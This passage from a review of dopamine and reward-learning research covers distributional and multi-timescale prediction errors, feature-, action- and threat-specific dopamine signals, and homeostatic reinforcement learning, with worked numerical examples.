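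Alternatively, the firing of dopamine neurons may be symmetric while the synapses that receive the dopamine are asymmetric. This would still be distributional learning, but it would predict no correlation with the asymmetry of firing. Both mechanisms could operate together.

Some later accounts of the same data question whether the brain has a probabilistic code for value at all, according to *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Efficient coding could be one reason for diversity without such a code. A neuron can fire only within a limited range of rates, so a population with reversal points spread over the common rewards can distinguish those rewards more finely than a population of identical neurons. The spread might then help encode the present reward accurately, without any downstream circuit using it as a set of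 predictions.

The theory is about learning rates, but the mouse recordings show only firing. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* provides evidence about learning itself, from the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. Neurons there differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. Their value predictions also varied, and this variation correlated with asymmetric responses. These are cortical neurons, so the result doesn't establish that dopamine neurons caused the differences.

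### How the striatum might divide the distribution

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lowet and colleagues, also from Uchida's laboratory, looked for the distribution in the striatum, where dopamine is supposed to train the predictions. Thirsty mice learned six odours. Two "Nothing" odours led to no water, two "Fixed" odours always led to 4 microlitres, and two "Variable" odours led to 2 or 6 microlitres with equal odds. The mice licked equally in anticipation of Fixed and Variable rewards, and their faces, pupils and running didn't differ reliably between the two either.

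The group recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice. Activity differed more between a Fixed and a Variable odour than between two odours with the same distribution. A decoder trained to separate one Fixed odour from one Variable odour also separated the other pair better than chance, so the signal wasn't tied to particular smells. The pattern that separated Fixed from Variable odours explained only about 10% of the variation across odours, while the main pattern, which separated rewarded from unrewarded odours, explained about 73%. Fewer individual neurons tracked variance than would be expected from preferences for particular odours alone.

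To explain the pattern, the group proposed a model of the striatum's two main cell types, D1 and D2 neurons. In the model, a burst of dopamine strengthens the active synapses on D1 neurons, and a dip strengthens those on D2 neurons. D1 neurons therefore learn more from positive errors, which makes their predictions optimistic, and D2 neurons learn more from negative errors, which makes theirs pessimistic. D2 neurons also encode value inversely, firing less when the predicted value is higher.

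Expectiles make this testable. If the Variable odour signals a reward of 2 or 6 with equal odds, a unit's prediction settles at 2 + 4τ. An optimistic unit with τ = 0.8 therefore predicts 5.2, and a pessimistic unit with τ = 0.2 predicts 2.8. Both predict 4 for the Fixed odour and 0 for Nothing, so Variable is further from Nothing than Fixed is for the optimistic unit, and closer for the pessimistic one. The group imaged 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons, in four mice each, and found this reversal. The main pattern of activity put Variable further from Nothing than Fixed in D1 neurons, and closer in D2 neurons.

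Lowet and colleagues also used a toxin in five mice to destroy dopamine inputs to the lateral part of the ventral striatum on one side of the brain before training. On that side, the difference between Fixed and Variable odours weakened, as the model predicts, but the difference between rewarded and unrewarded odours survived. The model has trouble explaining that survival, because it uses dopamine to train every prediction, and therefore their average. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, that the intact side may have supplied the average through the cortex or, more radically, that learning average value may not require dopamine.

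For the other manipulation, they used light to excite or inhibit D1 or D2 neurons in 25 mice during the two seconds between odour and water. In the model, they fixed the affected units at an extreme, left the others alone and took the average of all units as the animal's estimate. The model reproduced the changes in licking, including differences between odours under the same manipulation. A version of the model that used quantiles fitted about equally well, so the licking data don't show which statistic the brain learns.

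The striatum's two opposed cell types can also be explained without the striatum encoding a full distribution. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* presents the OpAL* model, in which one pathway emphasises each action's history of good outcomes and the other its history of bad ones. Dopamine amplifies whichever pathway suits the current environment, so the two cell types have different jobs in choosing actions. The imaging result about Variable odours is more specific to the distributional model.

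The evidence for D2 neurons is still weaker. *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons* (Daw, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the selectivity of D1 neurons rose in step with behaviour within a single session, while D2 neurons changed only modestly. Lowet's model allows for this difference because its D1 neurons learn positive associations faster. The model is harder to reconcile with Campbell's laser experiment, in which D2 neurons showed no sign of the prediction, because even a pessimistic unit should learn to expect some reward from an odour that usually precedes it.

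### Several discount rates reveal when a reward will come

Units can differ in how steeply they discount the future as well as in optimism. A single value confuses size with delay. With γ = 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 4 in three seconds both have a value of 0.5. A second unit with γ = 0.9 gives them values of 0.9 and about 2.92. Dividing the first unit's value by the second's removes the size, because both values are proportional to it:

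V₁/V₂ = (0.5/0.9)^t

The ratio is about 0.56 for the small reward, so t is one second, and about 0.17 for the large one, so t is three seconds. Once the delay is known, either value gives the size. If rewards could come at several different times, the brain would need more units, each supplying one equation:

V_i = E(r₀) + γ_i E(r₁) + γ_i² E(r₂) + …

Here E(r_t) is the reward expected t steps from now. The whole set is a discrete version of the Laplace transform, which can be inverted to recover the expected reward at each time.

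*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a set of discount rates in mice. Four odours signalled water after delays of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Of 50 dopamine neurons in the VTA, some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

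The group estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials, then applied the inverse transform to the odour responses from the other half. This recovered approximately when the water arrived. For every delay except the shortest, the prediction was better than that of a model with a single discount factor. The prediction disappeared when the group shuffled the neurons' identities.

The mixture may also explain a long-standing mismatch between theory and behaviour. In TD learning, value falls by a constant fraction per second, but people and animals tend to discount steeply at first and then more gradually. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that a set of units with different constant rates together produces this pattern. Averaging units with γ of 0.2 and 0.9 gives a value of 0.55 after one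 second, 0.43 after two and 0.37 after three, so the drop gets smaller each time. In Masset's recordings, constant-rate discounting fitted the single neurons better than the hyperbolic curve that usually describes the behaviour of whole animals.

A second task involved a virtual corridor with water at the end. Of 90 dopamine neurons, 53 ramped up on the approach and 32 ramped down. The continuous TD error, dV/dt + ln(γ) · V, can produce both patterns. The first term grows as the water gets closer, while the second is negative. With a high γ the second term is small, so activity rises, but with a low γ it is large enough to make activity fall as V increases. Across the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two estimates of a neuron's discount factor correlated at 0.45, which suggests that discounting is partly a fixed property of the cell.

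It is less certain that each neuron trains a separate prediction. Masset and colleagues could explain the ramps either with one value shared by all the neurons or with a separate value for each. If the neurons trained only a shared value, most of the timing information would be lost in learning. The neurons' discount factors also showed no relation to how the mice licked. Anatomy may keep some of the timescales separate, since *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine in rats reflects long time horizons in the ventral striatum and progressively shorter ones towards the dorsolateral striatum.

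*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns the joint distribution of reward size and delay from units that vary in both discounting and sensitivity to size. For example, one odour might bring either 2 microlitres after one second or 6 after five, and another either 6 after one second or 2 after five. Both odours have the same possible sizes and delays, so only a joint distribution shows that the second odour's large reward comes early. This matters to an animal that may have to leave soon.

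Dopamine neurons in their mice varied in both respects, and the group decoded a two-dimensional map of reward size and time from the first 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue. The decoded times correlated with the animals' anticipatory behaviour, whereas Masset found no such link when comparing individual neurons with licking. The sample was small, with 43 identified neurons from six mice, and 17 of the neurons came from one animal.

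### The reward they share

In the distributional TD error, every unit receives the same reward r, while the predictions V_i and V_j vary. The units differ only in how they use the reward. The timing models also let the discount factor γ vary between units, but r is still common to all. Other models split the error itself by feature or by action, whereas the distributional and timing models use a single reward to train many predictions.

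Dabney's group came closest to specifying a reward function when they converted each volume of liquid into an estimated utility, because 20 microlitres may not be worth twice as much to a mouse as 10. This conversion helps the model fit the recordings, but it doesn't identify what the mouse senses or which cells turn volume into utility.

Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, suggest that chronic stress silences mainly the optimistic dopamine neurons. In the example with a reward of 0 or 10, units at 2, 5 and 8 have an average prediction of 5. If the top unit drops out, the average falls to 3.5, although the rewards have not changed. They see it as an advantage that their proposal explains lower predictions without a change in the reward itself, because there is surprisingly little evidence that depression reduces the pleasure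 of an immediate reward. They acknowledge that the selective loss of optimistic neurons is still a conjecture.

If a long drink reduced thirst and so halved the value of each drop, the outcomes in the example would become 0 and 5, and a unit with asymmetry τ would learn to lower its prediction from 10τ to 5τ. The model can account for this relearning, but some other circuit has to lower the value of each drop as thirst falls.

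## Dopamine neurons that report different errors

A more complicated task revealed variety among dopamine neurons that differences in optimism and discounting can't explain. For *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (2019), Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues imaged dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice as they ran through a virtual maze. Towers appeared briefly on both sides of a long corridor, and to get water, the mouse had to turn at the end towards the side where more towers had appeared. On average, the correct side had 6.4 towers and the other side had 1.3.

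During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, some to its movements or the direction it faced, and others to towers on one side. At the end of the run, their responses were much more alike, and most neurons responded more to water than to its absence. Nathaniel Daw, who worked on the study, told The Transmitter that he had expected the standard RPE model to explain the data easily, but it didn't.

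### What can differ between two neurons

If every dopamine neuron computes its own error, the error of neuron i is

δ_i = r_i + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s)

Two neurons can differ in the features used for their predictions. One might receive the part of the value that comes from an odour and the other the part that comes from a light, while both receive the same reward. They can also differ in what their dopamine trains. In one part of the striatum, it might train a prediction of how good an odour is, and in another, the choice of which way to turn after a sound. The reward term r_i might also differ, so that one neuron receives a signal about water and the other about pain.

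These possibilities are easy to confuse because each makes recorded responses vary between neurons. But only a difference in reward is evidence about where reward comes from. Neurons that receive information about different features or train different circuits could all share one reward signal from one source. For example, a neuron may fire in response to a tower because it receives a prediction based on towers, even if nothing in the brain treats towers as rewarding.

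### One reward shared among features

In 2024 Daw, his Princeton colleague Ilana Witten and others published a model that attributes dopamine neurons' varied responses in the maze to features of the animal's situation. The model starts from the anatomical fact that no dopamine neuron receives input from the whole brain, so each one gets only partial information about that situation.

The model describes that situation with N features. Each feature φ_i is a number, such as the mouse's distance along the corridor or whether a tower is in view on the left. Value is a weighted sum of the features:

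V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_Nφ_N(s)

In the standard model, dopamine neurons receive the completed sum. In the feature-specific model, the pathways from the cortex through the striatum to the midbrain stay partly separate. In the simplest case, each neuron receives only one term of the sum, along with an equal share of the reward:

δ_i = r/N + γw_iφ_i(s′) − w_iφ_i(s)

The N errors add up to r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the ordinary TD error.

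Suppose an odour and a light come on together, one moment before water worth 1. The discount rate γ is 0.9, and the mouse has learned a weight of 0.8 for the odour and 0.2 for the light.

| | Odour neuron | Light neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour and light come on | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Water comes | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| No water comes | −0.80 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

When the water comes, the odour neuron's error is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the light neuron's is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. The errors cancel because the mouse fully expected the water, but each neuron still signals an error. Each neuron's response is exactly 0.5 higher when water comes than when it doesn't, because the two neurons share the reward equally. This reproduces the pattern in the maze, where responses varied before the outcome and were similar at the outcome. Averaging over many neurons would show only the last column, which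 may be why older results looked so much like the standard theory.

Nobody knows what features a mouse's brain uses, so the Princeton group used features from an artificial neural network instead. The network received video frames of the maze, processed them through three visual layers and a memory layer of 64 units, and chose which way to turn. It learned from reward alone, over about 130,000 trials, until at least 80% of its choices were correct. The group treated each of the 64 memory units as a feature and calculated an error for each one.

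Some of these errors varied with position, either rising or falling along the corridor, and others varied with the direction of view or the towers on one side. Direction of view had no effect on reward in the simulated corridor, so the errors evidently contained irrelevant information. They varied even with the wall pattern, which repeated every 43 centimetres. The same test could not be done with the mouse data because it requires a fixed direction of view.

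The network also predicted that neurons responding to towers on one side would respond more strongly when that side was already ahead. A tower on the leading side makes a correct choice more likely, and one on the trailing side makes it less likely. A neuron that only detects towers should respond equally to both, but the neurons in the mice responded more strongly to towers on the leading side, as predicted. The neurons also differed in how expectation changed their response to water. On average they responded more after a difficult trial, when reward was less certain, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied widely across 303 neurons. The odour and light neurons in the table differ in the same way.

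### Where the feature model falls short

Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objected in The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively. The network's features resemble the mouse's in kind, but nobody has shown that they predict a particular neuron's activity. The model also works with any set of features, so almost any pattern of responses during the run could be consistent with it. The comparison between confirming and disconfirming towers is better evidence because it tests whether a response behaves like an error, regardless of which feature is involved.

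In the basic model, dopamine from all the neurons mixes in the striatum, so the sum trains every weight and learning is identical to ordinary TD learning. If the mixing were incomplete, a blocking experiment could provide a behavioural test. Normally, an animal that already expects water after an odour learns little about a light presented with the odour, because the water no longer produces an error. If the odour and the light had separate errors that reached separate parts of the striatum, the odour would not block learning about the light.

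Some dopamine neurons also respond to visual features before those features have been paired with reward. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, trained mice to centre a striped pattern on a screen by turning a wheel left or right. Before training, the mice saw the patterns without any reward and could not turn the wheel. Dopamine axons in the dorsomedial striatum, the upper part near the brain's midline, already responded to patterns on the side of the screen opposite the axons. The response did not fade over 25 presentations, as a novelty response should. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side, and stimulating the axons when a pattern appeared there improved performance.

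This side preference fits the feature model because the region receives visual input. But a feature with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the error, so visual features would need a positive weight from the start. This weight would bias what the mouse learns about, but it would be a prediction of reward, not a reward. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues also consider it possible that the signal comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes vision and directs orienting movements.

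### Errors about actions

The tail (rearmost part) of the striatum receives dopamine mainly from neurons at the outer edge of the substantia nigra. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) argue that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2 and the mouse turns left, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After many left turns, the prediction might reach 0.9 and the error would fall to 0.1. The error strengthens the link between the sound and the turn whether or not the turn earned water.

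In their task, a mouse heard a cloud of mostly high or mostly low tones and chose the left or right port for water. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. It barely responded to reward, and it did not respond to the sounds when the mouse heard them outside the task.

Several other results suggest that the response signals an error rather than just movement, though a movement signal would also fit those observations. The response shrank over training, even after the group had accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the sound. When white noise replaced the familiar sound, the same turn evoked a larger response. A reward that was larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the response.

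The group then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choice. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose the side paired with stimulation, but the stimulation did not make them more likely to choose that side on the same trial. So the dopamine reinforced the action but did not trigger it. The mice also did not prefer a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it was not rewarding.

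The researchers excluded eight mice intended for recordings from the tail because the mice showed reward responses, which earlier studies had not found there. They examined six of the brains to check that the fibres had missed the tail. Excluding animals for this reason is risky when the claim is that the region has no reward response, although the stimulation results don't depend on the exclusion.

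A system that only repeats its past actions can't discover which action is right. In the group's simulations, such a system first chose left and right at random and then reinforced both equally. When it was combined with a second system that learned from RPEs, the two together learned faster than the second system alone. The RPE system found the correct turn, and the action system then made that choice stable. Results from mice fit this division of labour. Silencing the output neurons of the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

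The action error is a supervisory signal because the action taken serves as the correct answer for the circuit's prediction. Other circuits that have learned from reward usually choose that action, so it is not ground truth. The model adds something new for dopamine to train, but reward still enters only through the RPE system.

### Threat as a separate outcome

Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rises in response to air puffs and loud sounds, and when mice begin to avoid something. They proposed that it signals a threat prediction error, the difference between the threat an animal meets and the threat it expected. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in the same region of the same mice. However, their stimulation never made the mice avoid anything, even at higher power than was needed to change choices in the sound task.

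The region may receive dopamine from two populations of neurons. Recent genetic work supports this, having found that responses to threat and acceleration come from different types of dopamine neuron that both project there. If the threat population exists, its neurons differ from other dopamine neurons in the outcome term of their error, and not only in the features they receive or the output they train. The outcome is an air puff for the threat neurons and water for the others.

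Separate errors could be useful to an animal that finds water in a dangerous place. If a reward of +1 and a threat of −1 were added together, they would cancel, and the animal would learn nothing from either. With separate errors, it could learn both that the place has water and that it should be ready to run.

Dopamine neurons also specialise by outcome in animals other than mice. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* lists mammalian dopamine neurons that respond to good outcomes, to bad ones or to important events of either kind. Many of these subtypes project to different parts of the striatum, an arrangement similar to the compartments of the mushroom body, the fruit fly's centre for learning and memory.

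Of the kinds of variety in this section, threat is the most informative about the source of reward, because it implies that the brain evaluates some outcomes separately before dopamine neurons compute their errors. But the threat account assumes that an air puff is bad. A full answer would identify the circuit that classifies the puff as a threat and explain how strong a puff has to be to count as one.

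### Errors about events with no value

Animals also learn that one neutral event follows another. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dopamine signals errors in this kind of learning. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum while exposing rats to cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D, all without reward.

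All four cues evoked dopamine at first, and all the responses shrank with repetition, as they would if they reflected only novelty. But the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict from A and C, shrank faster and further. In a second group of rats, the experimenters later reversed each pair, so that B and D came without warning, and the responses to them returned. In a third group, they swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses to B and D increased again, so the rats had expected a particular cue, not just any second cue.

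Next, B was followed by food and D was not. The same recording sites now showed the usual reward error, with the response to food shrinking and the response to B growing. In the final test, rats that received no further manipulation looked for food more during A than during C, although neither cue had come directly before food.

The feature-specific model can't easily explain the first stage, because a cue with no value has a weight of zero and produces no error. Costa and colleagues argue that if new cues had some value because they might be informative, the responses to A and C should have grown, as the response to B did when B predicted food. They also note that rats won't work for cues that have had only this kind of training.

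Earlier experiments had shown that activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons changes learning about neutral cues, but those results could also mean that dopamine merely permits such learning. The new recordings make it more likely that dopamine carries an error signal. In the final test, however, dopamine responded about equally to A and C in the control rats, although they behaved differently towards the two. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) argue from data on rats and humans that groups of dopamine neurons also carry information about what was unexpected.

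A signal of this kind could train a predictive map called the successor representation. Each entry M(s, j) estimates how often feature j will occur after state s, with later occurrences counting for less. The error for feature j is

δ_j = f_j + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

where f_j is 1 if the feature occurs in the step from s to s′ and 0 otherwise. This is a TD error with a feature in place of reward. If the feature is reward itself, M is the ordinary value and δ_j is the ordinary RPE. The same population of neurons could then signal both kinds of error.

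The animal combines the map with the reward R(j) attached to each feature:

V(s) = M(s, 1)R(1) + M(s, 2)R(2) + …

If an odour always leads straight to water, M is 1, and a reward of 1 for water gives the odour a value of 1. If a long drink reduces the reward of water to 0.5, the odour's value immediately falls to 0.5. A distributional model would have to relearn its predictions gradually, with each new drop of water.

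The map doesn't fully explain behaviour. Costa and colleagues note that rats respond less to A if the food later loses its value. But A never led to food during training, so the map has no entry linking the two, and changing R(food) should leave the value of A unchanged. The rats seem to infer the link when they need it by chaining together the two steps from A to food, which the map alone can't account for.

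Nor does the map supply the numbers R(j), although keeping them separate from the predictions makes a change in thirst easy to include.

### Can one diffuse signal carry several errors?

Many of these proposals require dopamine to deliver more than one error, but its anatomy seems unsuited to that. A single dopamine neuron in the substantia nigra can branch through as much as 5% of the striatum, and dopamine spreads a short way from each release site. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that individual neurons also mix signals about reward and behaviour, so each error is unlikely to have its own separate channel.

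Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, used a simulation to show that the mixing need not destroy the information. Their example is a mouse that reaches for a food pellet and misses. A vector, meaning a list with one error for each direction, indicates whether the mouse should reach higher or further left, which the distance of the miss alone does not.

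The network had to reproduce a four-dimensional movement. Each of four dopamine cells carried the error for one dimension and released dopamine from ten randomly placed sites in a cube of simulated striatum. The dopamine concentration fell to about 37% of its value at the release site over one-tenth of the cube's side, so each striatal neuron received a different mix of the four errors.

A striatal neuron that receives mostly the first error and a little of the second will adjust its activity mainly to reduce the first. If the connections from the striatum to the output cells can also learn, they come to give that neuron a strong influence on the first dimension and a weaker influence on the second. The output connections thus adapt to the random mix of errors each neuron receives, a process called feedback alignment, so the correct errors don't have to be wired to the correct neurons in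 advance.

After 5,000 attempts, the network with varied dopamine had learned much better than one in which every striatal neuron received the same signal. The network with the uniform signal did no better than one with no learning in the striatum. The benefit of varied dopamine disappeared if dopamine spread so far that all the blends became alike, or so little that it barely reached the neurons.

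The simulation shows only that such a system is possible. The system requires learning in connections downstream of the striatum, and there is little direct evidence of such learning. The output cells must also receive the same errors as the dopamine cells, and the dopamine signal must be as fast as the movement unless synapses can filter out its slow part. To test whether animals use the pattern of dopamine release, Wärnberg and Kumar suggest exciting some dopamine axons while inhibiting others, which would scramble the pattern but keep the total release constant. If animals use the pattern, this should impair their learning of movements.

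The model assumes the four errors already exist. The motor cortex or cerebellum might compute them by comparing a movement with its goal, or the brain could build them from a single reward error and the random variation in its own movements. For example, if the paw drifts left and the outcome is better than expected, the error for that direction should favour moving left. In that case, a vector of errors would need only one reward signal, so the vector would not be evidence for several rewards.

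### Prediction error as a unifying idea

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, accept that the original RPE theory is probably too simple. They argue that a broader notion of prediction error can explain why dopamine ramps up as animals approach reward, why it responds to sensations and movements, and how it influences the choice of actions. But they acknowledge that some findings seem to need fundamentally different explanations.

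Later work has strengthened both the narrow and the broad version of this view. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) argues that the contingency experiment by Qian and colleagues supports the TD error account, as long as the animal's predictions are based on its beliefs about the task. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) considers what dopamine might teach beyond value, about associations between events.

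Namboodiri's criticism that theorists can choose states freely applies even more to the broader theory, because covering actions, threats and neutral cues as well as reward gives them more inputs to choose from.

The broader theory makes one testable prediction, that the response to any event should shrink as the event becomes predictable and return when the prediction fails. The action signal fit this prediction when white noise replaced the familiar sound, and the sensory signal fit it when the cues' pairings were swapped. However, Costa and colleagues don't require every error signal to fall below baseline when an expected event fails to occur. Without that dip, an error signal is hard to distinguish from a surprise signal, which is close to what some rival theories propose. For example, Erin Calipari's group at Vanderbilt found that both rewards and foot shocks triggered dopamine release,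 with the most for novel events, and concluded that the release tracks novelty.

Dudman and his colleague Luke Coddington propose that dopamine sets the rate at which an animal adjusts its behaviour. They point out that rewards still evoke substantial dopamine after thorough training, when a reward error should have vanished. The feature-specific model explains why individual neurons might keep responding, but their responses cancel in the table, so it doesn't explain why the average response persists. Nicolas Tritsch of McGill University argues that dopamine in the striatum fluctuates so much, even in mice sitting still, that a neuron there might struggle to detect the reward signal at all.

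Showing that every dopamine response is a prediction error would not explain why some events count as good. In songbirds, Jesse Goldberg's group at Cornell found dopamine signals for errors in how well a bird had sung, which implies that its brain compares the song with some standard. When a female answered a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and to his own singing and responded to her call instead. Prediction errors can describe each of these responses, but they don't explain why her call took priority over the water.

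## Reward computed as the reduction of bodily need

A drink is more rewarding to a thirsty mouse than to a sated one, but in most dopamine models the experimenter has to set the difference. Homeostatic reinforcement learning calculates it from the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin first published the theory in 2011 and developed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the process that keeps bodily variables such as temperature and blood sodium within narrow limits. In the theory, the primary reward of an outcome is how much closer it brings these variables to their setpoints. This approach revives Clark Hull's drive theory and adds a formula for reward and a learning algorithm that can use it.

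### Drive and reward

The theory represents the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. The current state is H = (h₁, …, h_N) and the setpoint is H* = (h₁*, …, h_N*). Drive measures the distance between them:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters. If both are 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. When an outcome changes the body by K, the reward is the fall in drive:

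r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If there is only one variable and n is twice m, drive is the square of the deviation. Suppose a mouse is 40 units short of water and each drink supplies 10 units.

| Drink | Water level relative to setpoint | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −40 to −30 | 1600 to 900 | 700 |
| Second | −30 to −20 | 900 to 400 | 500 |
| Third | −20 to −10 | 400 to 100 | 300 |
| Fourth | −10 to 0 | 100 to 0 | 100 |
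| Fifth | 0 to +10 | 0 to 100 | −100 |

Each successive drink of the same size gives less reward, and the fifth is a punishment because it takes the mouse past its setpoint. A single large drink can also overshoot: if the mouse is 10 units short, a drink of 10 gives a reward of 100, a drink of 20 gives 0 and a drink of 30 gives −300. A simpler rule, which *Reward Bases* suggests as one way to set motivation, multiplies the size of the drink by the current need. Under that rule, a bigger drink always gives a thirsty animal more reward, so experimenters could distinguish the two rules by offering drinks large enough to overshoot the setpoint.

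The squared drive also makes the mouse avoid risk. At a deficit of 40, a guaranteed drink of 10 earns a reward of 700. A gamble with an equal chance of no drink or a drink of 20 earns 0 or 1200, an average of 600.

When drive depends on several variables, one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. If n is 4 and m is 2, the first drink in the table still gives a reward of 700 to a mouse that isn't hungry. If the mouse is also 40 units short of food, the same drink gives about 427. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of such competition in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. But the effect depends on the exponents. If n were 2 and m were 1, drive would be a sum of squares, and hunger wouldn't change the reward from water.

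### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

The theory's main mathematical result is that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also minimises its deviation from the setpoint. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

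The animal can't change D₀, so if γ is below 1, it maximizes reward by minimizing the second bracket, the discounted sum of future drives.

With γ at 0.9, the first four drinks in the table earn a discounted total of about 1466. If the mouse first lets its deficit grow to 50 and then drinks until it recovers, the total is only about 1097. Without discounting, both routes earn 1600, because the later fall in drive makes up for the earlier rise. An undiscounted learner therefore gains no extra reward by avoiding a dangerous deviation, as long as it recovers in the end.

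The original proof covers paths that end at the setpoint. It also assumes that the animal judges correctly, on average, how an outcome will affect its body. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) proves a version for continuous time, in which reward is the rate at which drive falls.

Referees of the 2014 paper raised several problems with this result in their published reviews. One pointed out that it holds only under the theory's own definition of reward, and Keramati and Gutkin added the words "within this framework" to their abstract. The proof shows that a brain built this way would protect the body, which is a good reason for evolution to favour such a brain, but it doesn't show that brains are built this way. Keramati and Gutkin had also presented the result as the only principled explanation for why animals discount the future, but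 they withdrew that claim after a referee noted that the future is uncertain, which is another reason to discount it.

The same referee objected that many of the paths in the proof are impossible, since an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C never returns to normal. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint, moved one unit at a time and initially did not know which direction was better. None got more than 61 units from the setpoint in 1,500 steps, because each step outwards brought a punishment that made the next one less likely. This works for gradual changes such as hunger, but not for sudden dangers such as falling off a cliff, which give the animal no series of small punishments to learn from.

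The result also has a close relative in computer science. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes potential-based reward shaping, in which a designer guides a learner by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Φ can be any function of the state, and the addition never changes which behaviour is best. If Φ is minus the drive, the added term is D(H) − γD(H′), where H′ is the next bodily state. The homeostatic reward can then be split into two parts:

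D(H) − D(H′) = [D(H) − γD(H′)] − (1 − γ)D(H′)

The part in square brackets is pure shaping, so the best behaviour is the same as for an agent that gets nothing for drinking and receives a small penalty at every moment in proportion to its remaining need. The drive-reduction version should be easier to learn from, because the reward arrives with the drink. But once an animal is perfectly trained, researchers couldn't tell from its choices whether its brain rewards a reduction in need or penalises the need that remains. They would have to look at how the animal learns, or record its response to the drink itself.

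*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) starts with the problem of minimising drive and derives the reward that would let a standard learning algorithm solve it. This is exactly the reward that Keramati and Gutkin started with.

### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals eat before they are hungry or warm themselves before they are cold. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

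Warming up at the cue briefly increases drive, so a system that responds only to its present need would never do it. A learner that adds up future rewards comes to prefer warming up early, because this prevents a larger deviation later. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation allostasis. Some models of allostasis move the setpoint when a challenge is coming, but the homeostatic model produces the same behaviour with a fixed setpoint. Yoshida and colleagues extend the argument to fever, where a temporary rise in temperature can reduce the body's total deviation over time by helping it clear an infection.

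### Taste as an estimate of what a drink will do

Dopamine neurons respond to a drink almost at once, long before the water has reached the blood. The model therefore calculates reward from an estimate, K̂, of what the drink will do to the body, based on its taste and feel in the mouth:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body itself changes by the true amount, K. Saccharin can then be rewarding because its sweetness leads the brain to expect calories that the body does not receive.

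The separation between K̂ and K explains a 1969 experiment with thirsty pigeons. The birds had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly into the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst eased, but the second group never did switch. Yet water quenched thirst equally well by either route, since the birds stopped working after the same total amount. In the model, water in the stomach reduces drive without producing a reward, because K̂ is zero. If half of each portion goes to the mouth and half to the stomach, the simulated bird expects a half portion, works more slowly and stops at the same total.

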